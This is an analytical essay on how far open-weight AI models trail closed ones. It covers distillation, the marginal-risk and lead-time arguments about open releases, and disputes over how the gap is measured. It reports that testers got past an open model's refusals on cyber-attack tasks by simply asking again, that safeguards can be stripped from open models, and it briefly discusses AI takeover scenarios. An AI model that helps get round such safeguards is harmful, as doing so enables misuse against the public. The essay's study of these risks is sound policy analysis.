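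Chinese labs seem well staffed for this kind of work. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* reports that many core contributors are students, who are willing to do unglamorous work and good at problems that someone has already solved elsewhere. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that American labs ask technical applicants for an average of 5.5 years' experience, while Chinese labs ask for 1.6, or 3.4 counting only postings that give a figure. Some of the evidence about working culture comes from guided visits, and Brand says he would put "error bars" on what the labs told visitors.

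The companies also do original engineering. DeepSeek invented GRPO, and *POPE*, a paper by American researchers, used it in its experiments. DeepSeek also developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs.

Computing power is the weakest part of the sceptics' case. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Chinese labs partly compensate by using their chips carefully. Some devote three-fifths of them to research and only a fifth each to pre-training and post-training, Xu reported in Interconnected (2026). They also have fewer customers to serve. Their supply of chips may be improving too. Lambert and Brand believe that smuggling and the use of chips in third countries increased substantially in the months before July 2026, and say that Meituan very likely trained its newest LongCat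 model entirely on Chinese chips. Wu and colleagues found DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot recruiting people to build or run data centres.

Paid experts could supply some of the data that Chinese developers now get from Claude. American companies pay doctors, mathematicians and programmers to solve problems and write down their reasoning, then train models on the results. According to secondhand reports in Interconnects, Anthropic and OpenAI have paid over $10 million for a single reinforcement learning environment, meaning a set of tasks with the software to run and check them. Chinese researchers mostly build their own environments, and ByteDance and Alibaba have in-house labelling teams. By July, Lambert had heard of new Chinese data companies and of labs that wanted to buy from them.

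Xu argues in Interconnected that China's lack of a data industry is a market problem, far easier to solve than making advanced chips. He also expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to need distillation less than independent start-ups do, because they can use data from their other businesses. The large campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba-linked operators is evidence against that expectation.

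Distillation can still be important even if many other causes help open developers keep up. Epoch AI asks whether each cause helps companies with little computing power more than it helps the leaders, since an advantage that both share cannot close the gap. Because published ideas and experienced staff move in both directions, Epoch AI doubts that they can offset a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. It considers distillation the most compelling explanation it examined, though probably not sufficient either. Knowing that something works should also help followers more than the leader, who has to find out first.

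Open developers that keep up without distillation may still draw on US resources in other ways. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) count smuggled chips, purchased American training environments and staff returning from the United States as US-derived, along with distillation, whose influence they call plausibly significant. Toner adds theft, citing the January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, for taking confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. She also cites breaches at OpenAI in 2023 and at the data supplier Mercor in April 2026, but does not attribute either to China.

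### How much depends on the starting point

Someone can accept the argument from reinforcement learning and still think that distillation matters greatly. A problem on which all 16 attempts fail teaches the model nothing, so a great deal depends on getting at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of that is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

This is 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1% and 56% when $p$ is 5%. If a teacher raised the model's success rate on a set of hard problems from 0.1% to 5%, the model's benchmark score would barely change, but about 35 times as many of those problems would become useful for training.

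Such problems are common. Qu and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics training set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Encouraging more varied attempts didn't fix this. Adding easier problems made matters worse, because training kept improving the model on problems it could already solve.

Showing the model the opening of a human-written solution and letting it continue did work. The model still learned from its own attempts, and the improvement carried over to the same problems without the hint. *POPE* reports that the method solved 10% more of a hard training set. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), the average reward on hard problems from another mathematics dataset rose from 0.091 without a hint to 0.790 with the longest one. These results support the reply's claim that a modest outside input can matter a great deal,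 but that input need not come from Claude.

Some methods need no outside solution. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems into simpler variants and reports that up to 18.9% of the original problems became solvable, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) directs the model to a different strategy it already knows and succeeds on problems where every first attempt failed.

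*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that adding easy examples consistently got learning started, whereas in *POPE* even a closely related easy problem helped little. The different tasks may explain the apparent contradiction. The first paper used a graph-search puzzle, where the easy and hard versions are the same task at different sizes. The competition problems in *POPE* have less in common with each other.

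These experiments don't show how easily a developer could replace Claude as a teacher for long programming tasks. Many written solutions to mathematics problems already exist, but few people have recorded every step of a day's work on a large codebase. Qu and colleagues say that obtaining the long reasoning traces modern models use would be prohibitively expensive, which is why a model that can write them is attractive. The starting point probably matters most when a closed model has just acquired a skill that few others have.

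Lambert concedes much of this. In Interconnects he grants that a lab can get "massive performance boosts" by distilling a skill it has no training pipeline for, and on the podcast he put the gain at a few months in a specific domain. He still doesn't consider distillation crucial to Chinese post-training overall. In established areas such as mathematics and code, he says, the hard part is now creating problems that are difficult enough and checks that the model can't cheat. But a teacher model may help there too, since Anthropic says developers have used Claude to write reinforcement learning tasks.

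The missing experiment would train two copies of the same base model, one on outputs from the latest Claude and the other on outputs from an open model two generations older, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. Brand doubts that any lab will publish such a comparison, because the lab would have to reveal how it got the Claude data.

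## The case for treating the gap as a safety margin, and the case against

Open models are only months behind closed ones, but many people find even that gap reassuring. Some argue that a trailing model adds little to what closed models already offer, and others that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. People often treat these as one argument, although they depend on different facts and, in one respect, on opposite ones.

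### A trailing model adds little

The marginal-risk version goes like this:

1. Developers and governments should judge a release by the harm it adds to what people can already do.
2. Closed models at least as capable as the new open model have been on sale for months.
3. Anyone who wants to misuse the open model could already get about as much help from those closed models, or from older open models and ordinary tools.
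4. So the release adds little harm.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the most careful method for testing such a claim in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They objected to studies that showed, for example, that a language model could describe dangerous pathogens, but did not check whether a web search would find the same facts. They ask anyone warning of a danger to name the misuse and the people behind it, describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models, show what open models add, consider how defences could adapt, and state their assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked fell short on at least one step.

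They then examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and a closed provider would struggle to tell attackers from defenders. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable added risk, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and run it on a laptop, whereas closed providers could enforce limits. The answer depended largely on how well a provider's control could prevent each misuse.

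The conclusion about software vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption needs checking again, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now tests models on simulated attacks that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of the US telecommunications agency's 2024 report on open weights, counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed weights, from other technologies such as search engines, and from the open models already in circulation.

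The first condition compares open weights with similar models behind a service, so any harm that results from losing the service's filters and account bans counts as marginal risk. NTIA also warned that releasing another unsafe system is not wise just because others exist.

### A lag gives defenders time

The lead-time version accepts that open models will eventually be able to do dangerous things:

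1. Dangerous capabilities appear in closed models some months before they appear in open ones.
2. In the meantime, closed providers keep most attackers from using them.
3. Defenders can learn from the closed models what is coming.
4. They can put defences in place before open models catch up.
5. So a capability does much less damage by the time anyone can use it freely.

Toner made the best case for treating the gap as a safety margin in 2025, when she called the lag an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was answering Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that terrorists could misuse advanced AI catastrophically, but she objects that the cost of reaching any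 fixed level of capability falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns enough soil to extract it from.

Toner therefore distinguishes two policy aims. A government that wants to know who leads in AI can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. A government that wants to stop novices from attacking the power grid has to restrict a fixed level of capability, and that becomes harder every year. She would use the delay to train infrastructure operators, build the best models' cyber skills into widely used defensive software, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged similar work to complement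 limits on the models.

Toner values the present delay between closed models and their open equivalents and supports limited efforts to lengthen it, so this is not an argument for releasing models sooner. NTIA's *Recommendations* similarly advise the US government to monitor the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's arrival in closed models and its arrival in open ones. Officials would use closed models as an early indication of what open models will be able to do, because restrictions work best if imposed before an open model has the capability.

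AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the lag as preparation time for cyber defence and estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Whether that is enough depends on the defence. If defenders need $w$ months to recognise a new capability and $d$ months to build and deploy a response, a lag of $L$ months protects them only if

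$$w + d \le L$$

Defenders can sometimes patch software within a lag of this size, though replacing old equipment in a hospital or power station takes longer. Biological threats are harder still to defend against. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares such a defence to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

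With good forecasting, the buffer can begin before a capability fully arrives, which makes $w$ zero or even negative. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices make known pathogens. She concedes that it may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once or someone finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Where the two versions conflict

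The marginal-risk version of the argument holds only if attackers can already get what they want from closed models, while the lead-time version holds only if closed providers are keeping them out. These conditions cannot both be true for the same capability and the same attackers. If the providers' safeguards fail, an open release adds little risk, but defenders never had a head start. If the safeguards work, defenders get months to prepare, but the open release then removes an effective protection.

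Someone could defend both arguments by applying them to different people. A state's hackers may get around a closed provider's filters with false accounts and careful prompts, so an open release gives them little, but it gives amateurs a great deal. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues for worrying about amateurs, because unskilled people who want to kill many others may benefit most from AI and are the ones a closed provider could block.

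Restrictions on closed services don't prevent all misuse. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using mostly closed AI to plan attacks. This partly supports the marginal-risk version, but the report doesn't show how many requests the providers blocked or what the militants would have done with an open model.

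The evidence on open models is clearer. Safeguards barely slowed AISI's cyber tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. They also found open models much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far in the attack than the Claude models did, but an attacker with thousands of possible targets might still prefer it because of its price, which a comparison of capability alone leaves out.

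### What a release makes permanent

The gap compares models on a particular date, but developers cannot recall an open model once they have released it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that people exploiting a flaw have every reason not to install a later fix. A misjudgement about an open model is therefore more serious than the same misjudgement about a closed one. A release may also look harmless next to a closed model whose provider later retires it or tightens its filters, while copies of the open model remain in use. Better fine-tuning methods discovered years later will work on those copies too.

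Hosting sites can still take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to casual misuse, though motivated people can find another copy.

The irreversibility of a release matters less if another developer would soon have published an equally capable model anyway. If that would have happened two months later, withholding the release delays open access to those capabilities by two months. The falling costs that Toner describes make this likely in most cases. Irreversibility is therefore strongest as an objection to the first open model that reaches a dangerous level of capability, and fairly weak as an objection to the tenth.

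That creates a problem for anyone who approves releases one at a time. Let $H_k$ be the expected yearly harm after the $k$-th open release. The marginal risk of that release is $H_k - H_{k-1}$, and over $n$ releases the differences add up:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(H_k - H_{k-1}) = H_n - H_0$$

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one. A rule that approved any release that raised expected harm by up to 1% could let thirty releases raise it by about 35%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this accumulation, and Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether it has changed what they can safely release.

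The industry's usual reply is that openness also helps defenders. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated July 24, 2026, cites the example of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Seger and colleagues accept that openness has made ordinary software safer, but doubt that it will do the same for AI models. Programmers can usually patch a bug once they find it, but researchers who find a dangerous behaviour in a model may not know how to remove it, and meanwhile anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. Attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so releasing it may weaken the safeguards of closed models too.

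### A trailing model can still be dangerous

Suppose a model can help an amateur build a weapon once it reaches a fixed level of capability. If the closed frontier passed that level a year ago and open models are six months behind, open models passed it six months ago. The gap determines when open models reach the level, but not where the level is. Seger and colleagues also treat risk in absolute terms, arguing that some models will be too risky to open "at least initially", whatever the closed frontier can do by then, though better defences may later make them safe to release.

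Open models may lag closed ones overall but nearly match them on a particular skill, as one biology test shows. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on troubleshooting and practical laboratory knowledge. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The gap therefore left almost no safety margin for this skill, although doing well on such questions isn't the same as making a pathogen.

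Tse and colleagues try to use both kinds of standard. They say developers should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, since nobody can control who uses it or how. They also match the amount of testing to the model's distance from the frontier, and recommend only a simplified evaluation for models well below it. These two rules can conflict. Once the frontier is far past a dangerous level of capability, a model well below the frontier could still be above that level, and a simplified evaluation might miss the danger.

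### The same gap, different policies

These disagreements became public after Kimi K3's announcement in July 2026, when reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed the letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), but Anthropic did not.

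Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that a ban on American businesses would not stop terrorists. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for military domination or repression. He said a ban would not address this either, because such a government could train a model in secret and never release it. He wants to keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and says testing should settle the matter.

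The US government's voluntary review of new models has apparently excluded open-weight ones so far, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

Several safety organisations favour a middle course between a ban and unconditional release. The Centre for Future Generations argues in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) that developers should open a model only as far as they have demonstrated its safety, and that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend staged release for models of intermediate risk. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai first let vetted security partners test, then offered as a service, and only then released as downloadable weights. Anthropic still argued in September that the model posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify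 it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Staged release can give defenders more time, but developers cannot recall the weights once they have published them.

People who worry most about losing control of AI often care less about open weights. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that governments should stop frontier development because the greatest danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. He sees no need to ban open models because he thinks they are too far behind the frontier to pose that danger, especially compared with companies' unreleased internal models. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open models. His argument depends on the lag in AI research ability, but a model too weak at AI research to pose that danger could still be useful to a hacker.

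The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the risk of misuse against the risk of an AI takeover. Its author thinks open weights make a takeover less likely, because they help safety researchers and make the public more aware of what AI can do, but guesses that open models able to significantly help amateurs cause harm would lead to around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Someone might accept that many deaths from misuse if they thought openness made human extinction even slightly less likely.

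Neither version of gap-based reasoning was designed to cover an AI takeover. Toner says hers doesn't apply to one because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Kapoor and colleagues set takeover aside as speculative. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

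Other people fear what a few companies or governments could do with exclusive control. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on the dangers of opening the most capable models, now works at the Tony Blair Institute. In October 2026 she described preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, *Media Monitor* reports. She may not have changed her mind, since the 2023 paper already counted wider control of AI as a benefit of openness. For the riskiest models, however, it suggested pursuing that benefit through democratic oversight and controlled access instead. Kapoor and colleagues add that open weights let more people decide how a model should behave but do little about concentration among chip makers.

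Enforcement could also concentrate power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear non-proliferation has required decades of diplomacy and inspections, and was enforceable partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Model weights, by contrast, are files that anyone can copy. Amodei also fears concentrated power, but in Beijing, so he wants tighter control of chips.

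### Which premises evidence can settle

The first premise of the marginal-risk version, that only the harm a release adds should count against it, is a judgement about responsibility that no measurement can confirm. The other premises are factual. Measurement also cannot determine how much misuse is worth accepting for cheaper software or less concentrated power, and Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not weigh benefits against risks.

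| Factual premise | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Closed models with the same dangerous skill came out months earlier | Identical tests of open and closed models on that skill, with equal effort to get the best from each |
| Attackers can already get the same help elsewhere | Trials comparing people who use an open model without safeguards, a closed service or only web search |
| Closed providers keep most attackers out | Independent attempts to get past their safeguards, and records of real misuse |
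| Defenders can see what is coming | Whether tests of closed models detected past capabilities before open models had them |
| Defences arrive in time | The time from a capability's first appearance to the point where most exposed organisations have a defence |

The last row requires data on hospitals, utilities and vaccine makers, which no AI benchmark provides. Another difficulty, which NTIA identified in 2024, is that research mostly examines models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model may appear only after its release. Testing closed models early helps if the next open model resembles them in the skills that matter.

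## How large the gap is and why measurements disagree

Estimates published in 2026 put the best open-weight models anywhere from two to ten months behind the best closed models. The estimates cover many of the same models, and some use the same test scores. They differ mainly in which tests they include and what an open model must achieve to count as having caught up.

### Turning index scores into months

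Epoch AI calculates a separate gap for every day of the period it studies. For each day, its researchers take the open-weight model with the highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then look back for the last day on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that open model. Write $c_o(t)$ for the best open model's score on day $t$ and $c_f(s)$ for the leader's score on an earlier day $s$. The gap is

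$$G(t) = t - \max\{\,s \le t : c_f(s)\ \text{not significantly above}\ c_o(t)\,\}$$

The published figure is the average of $G(t)$ over every day of the study period, which ran from January 1 to May 28 in the May 2026 study.

Because ECI scores are estimates, the researchers test whether a difference is significant by resampling their benchmark scores at random many times and refitting the index each time. They treat an open model as having caught up if it beats the old leader in at least 5% of these refits. By this generous rule, open models were four months behind on average. When the researchers required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the old leader's, the average rose to six months.

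Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, shows how the two rules differ. It scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 18). Under the strict rule, it had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so it was five months behind on the day it came out. But the uncertainty in both Kimi K2.6's and Gemini 3 Pro's scores is several points. Under the generous rule, Kimi K2.6 can therefore count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, and the gap starts only with the release of a clearly better closed model. Noisier scores produce shorter gaps under this rule, because a model with few test results is hard to tell apart from a better one.

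The same study found an average difference of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI likens this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, more than twice the four-month lag. The generous rule probably explains much of the mismatch, since it ignores a difference of a few points when measuring the lag. But anyone who sees only "four months" will picture a smaller difference in ability than the scores suggest.

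Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months, from October 2025, used a different method. It drew one line for the frontier and another for the best open models, then averaged the time between them over the levels of the index that both had reached since 2023. The result was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and the average difference in score was 7 points. This method gives every level of capability equal weight, whereas the newer one gives every day equal weight. The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that the gap grew, and four months is well inside the earlier interval. The gap also varied a lot around the average. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

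Epoch AI also compares models by country, and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It again counted day by day, but treated two models as equal only if their scores were within one point. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The leading open models at that time included American ones such as Llama, so open models were closer to the frontier than Chinese models. The two comparisons have since become similar, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

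### When the clock starts and stops

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gets shorter lags by measuring on the day an open model's weights come out. He counts the days since the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. By this count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on December 1. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

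A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model that it had drawn level with, Claude Fable 5.1, had changed. If each new open leader starts $L$ days behind and the next one arrives after $P$ days, the average over all days is

$$\bar{G} = L + \frac{P}{2}$$

If the lag started at 64 days and a new leader appeared every 90 days, the average lag would be 109 days, or about three and a half months. So Raschka's estimate of two months at release is closer to Epoch AI's four-month average than it looks.

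The choice of rule matters more when the closed frontier makes a large jump. Raschka's rule counts DeepSeek-R1's 130-day lag from September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. R1 scored higher than every earlier closed model, but the rule did not require it to beat o1-preview itself. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long an open model took to close the gap that o1-preview had opened. R1 was still 12.1 points short on its tests, and the gap closed only with DeepSeek's updated version of May 2025, a lag of eight and a half months instead of a little over four. The analysis also used different tests from Raschka's, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

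The date of an open release can be ambiguous too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 but said the weights would follow at the end of the month, and Z.ai let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Raschka counts from the date the weights are published; counting from the announcement would give a shorter lag for the same model.

### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so the answers may get into a model's training text by accident. A developer can also build reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble the questions, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. The owners of private benchmarks withhold most or all of their questions to prevent this.

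A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The analysts divided each benchmark into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one, which gave about 110 measurements. Epoch AI also says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to public ones, and gives this as a reason its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low.

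Closed developers also tune to public tests, so tuning narrows the measured gap only if open developers do more of it. The gap is four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that they do, but part of this difference may come from how testers run the private tests. To keep their questions secret, some testers avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other companies that host the open models, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and closed providers have seen some ARC-AGI questions because testers sent them through the providers' services. Both kinds of exposure would make closed models look better than they are.

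The threshold method can also produce long lags. When an open model crosses several thresholds at once, the method records a separate lag for each, including thresholds that closed models crossed long before. Kimi K2.5 produced one lag of about ten months this way, although it was less far behind overall. The private result is therefore best compared with the public result from the same analysis, because comparing it with Epoch AI's four-month figure would mix a difference between tests with a difference between methods.

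Neither kind of benchmark is quite like real work. Cloutier and colleagues concede that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better tools Anthropic has built around its models, and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

### Which skills the tests cover

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That makes the lag about six months overall and four in cyber. Epoch AI's figures instead show a shorter lag overall, at four months, than in cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI for cyber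 skills and estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. So it is unclear whether open models are further behind in cyber than they are overall.

The lag can also vary within cyber, as AISI's tests show. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience in security. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack across a company network of about 20 computers. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and says they don't show whether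 a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

GLM-5.3's results differ even more from test to test. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.8% and 83.6%. On ExploitBench, where a model has to develop working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In another test, which had a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The CyberGym results alone suggest that there is no gap, but such close scores may also mean that the test no longer separates leading models.

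Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) emphasise in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it about five months before. This compares what the two models can do at all, so it doesn't establish that they do it equally well or often.

Another cyber estimate, from Lyptus Research, puts open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete. Since 2024 that length has doubled every 5.7 months, so a lag of that size means open models can complete tasks about half as long as closed models can. The researchers also found that raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two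 million to ten million tokens increased the length of the tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the same doubling rate, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the whole lag. A comparison that gave one side a larger token budget could therefore make the gap look much larger or smaller.

There are fewer estimates for other skills. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with its best closed model on biology laboratory questions and found the two nearly level, but did not give a lag in months.

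A single index averages over such differences, and it also doesn't show that the best closed model varies by skill. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and a mathematics score of 170, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering with 167. A company choosing a model for one kind of work would compare an open model with the leading model for that work, and the gap may be larger than the gap to the overall leader.

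Index makers also change their tests over time. Artificial Analysis uses different tests in different versions of its Intelligence Index, so Raschka used the firm's Progress Index to compare models from different years. Models eventually get nearly everything right on an old test, which then hardly distinguishes between them. Replacing it with a harder test can widen the measured gap. Suppose two models have capabilities of 10 and 8 in the formula behind the ECI, and the slope is 1. On a test of difficulty 6 they should score 98% and 88%, ten points apart. On a test of difficulty 10 they should score 50% and 12%, 38 points apart. An index that simply averages scores would show the weaker model falling a long way behind after the revision, although neither model had changed. The ECI avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of each test.

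### Closed models that are not on sale

All these estimates date the closed frontier by models that people outside the developer could test, and most use public releases. Companies usually have a stronger model for some time before outsiders can test it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They suppose that Anthropic may have finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5.

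Let $L$ be the lag between two public releases, and let $h_c$ and $h_o$ be the time that the closed and the open developer held their models back. The lag between the developers themselves is then

$$L_{\text{dev}} = L + h_c - h_o$$

Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when it came out. If Anthropic already had an equally good model 114 days before it released Fable 5, Amazon reached that level 289 days after Anthropic did, minus however long Amazon held Ergo back. Cloutier and colleagues argue that such release delays are nothing new and so can't explain why open models have been catching up faster. A constant delay would not affect the trend, but it would make every estimate of the gap understate the lead in research.

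The size of the gap depends on whether limited releases count. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software in April, and Fable 5 reached the public in June. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Even if all three models were equally good, GLM-5.3 would be about four months behind Anthropic if the count starts in April, or two if it starts in June.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

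Some measures show the gap shrinking and others show it growing. CAISI, Lyptus and Barry each give only one estimate, so none of them shows how the gap has changed over time.

| Measure | Latest estimate | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all skills | 4 months, 8 points | Unclear, because the 2025 figures of 3 months and 7 points used another method |
| Raschka, best open model at release | 64 days | Shrinking since DeepSeek-R1's 130 days, but little different from 71 days in 2024 |
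| 17 benchmarks, public tests | 4–6 months | Growing since January 2025 |
| 17 benchmarks, private tests | 8–10 months | Growing since January 2025 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, first leading model of each era | 4.8–6 months | Shrinking, from 8.5 months |
| AISI, cyber | 4–7 months | Shrinking, from 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, China behind the US | 7 months on average | Down from 14 months in May 2024 to about 8 in December 2025 |

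Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim, that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each new era of AI. They distinguish an early era of simple questions and answers, an era of reasoning models that began with o1-preview, and an era of agents that began in late 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5. They test each era's models on benchmarks from that time. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

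The gap nearly halved if it fell from 8.5 months to 4.8, but not if it fell only to six, and GPT-5.2 was the stronger of the two closed models on the authors' own tests. The trend also depends on the 8.5 months for the reasoning era. If Raschka's 130 days is used instead, open models became slightly slower to catch up. Three eras are few points for a trend, and the authors had to judge which closed model began each one.

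AISI has better evidence because it measured both periods with similar tests. In 2025 it found open models released between January and September to be six to ten months behind. But the newer range comes from only two open models, and the closed models they matched came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat those jumps.

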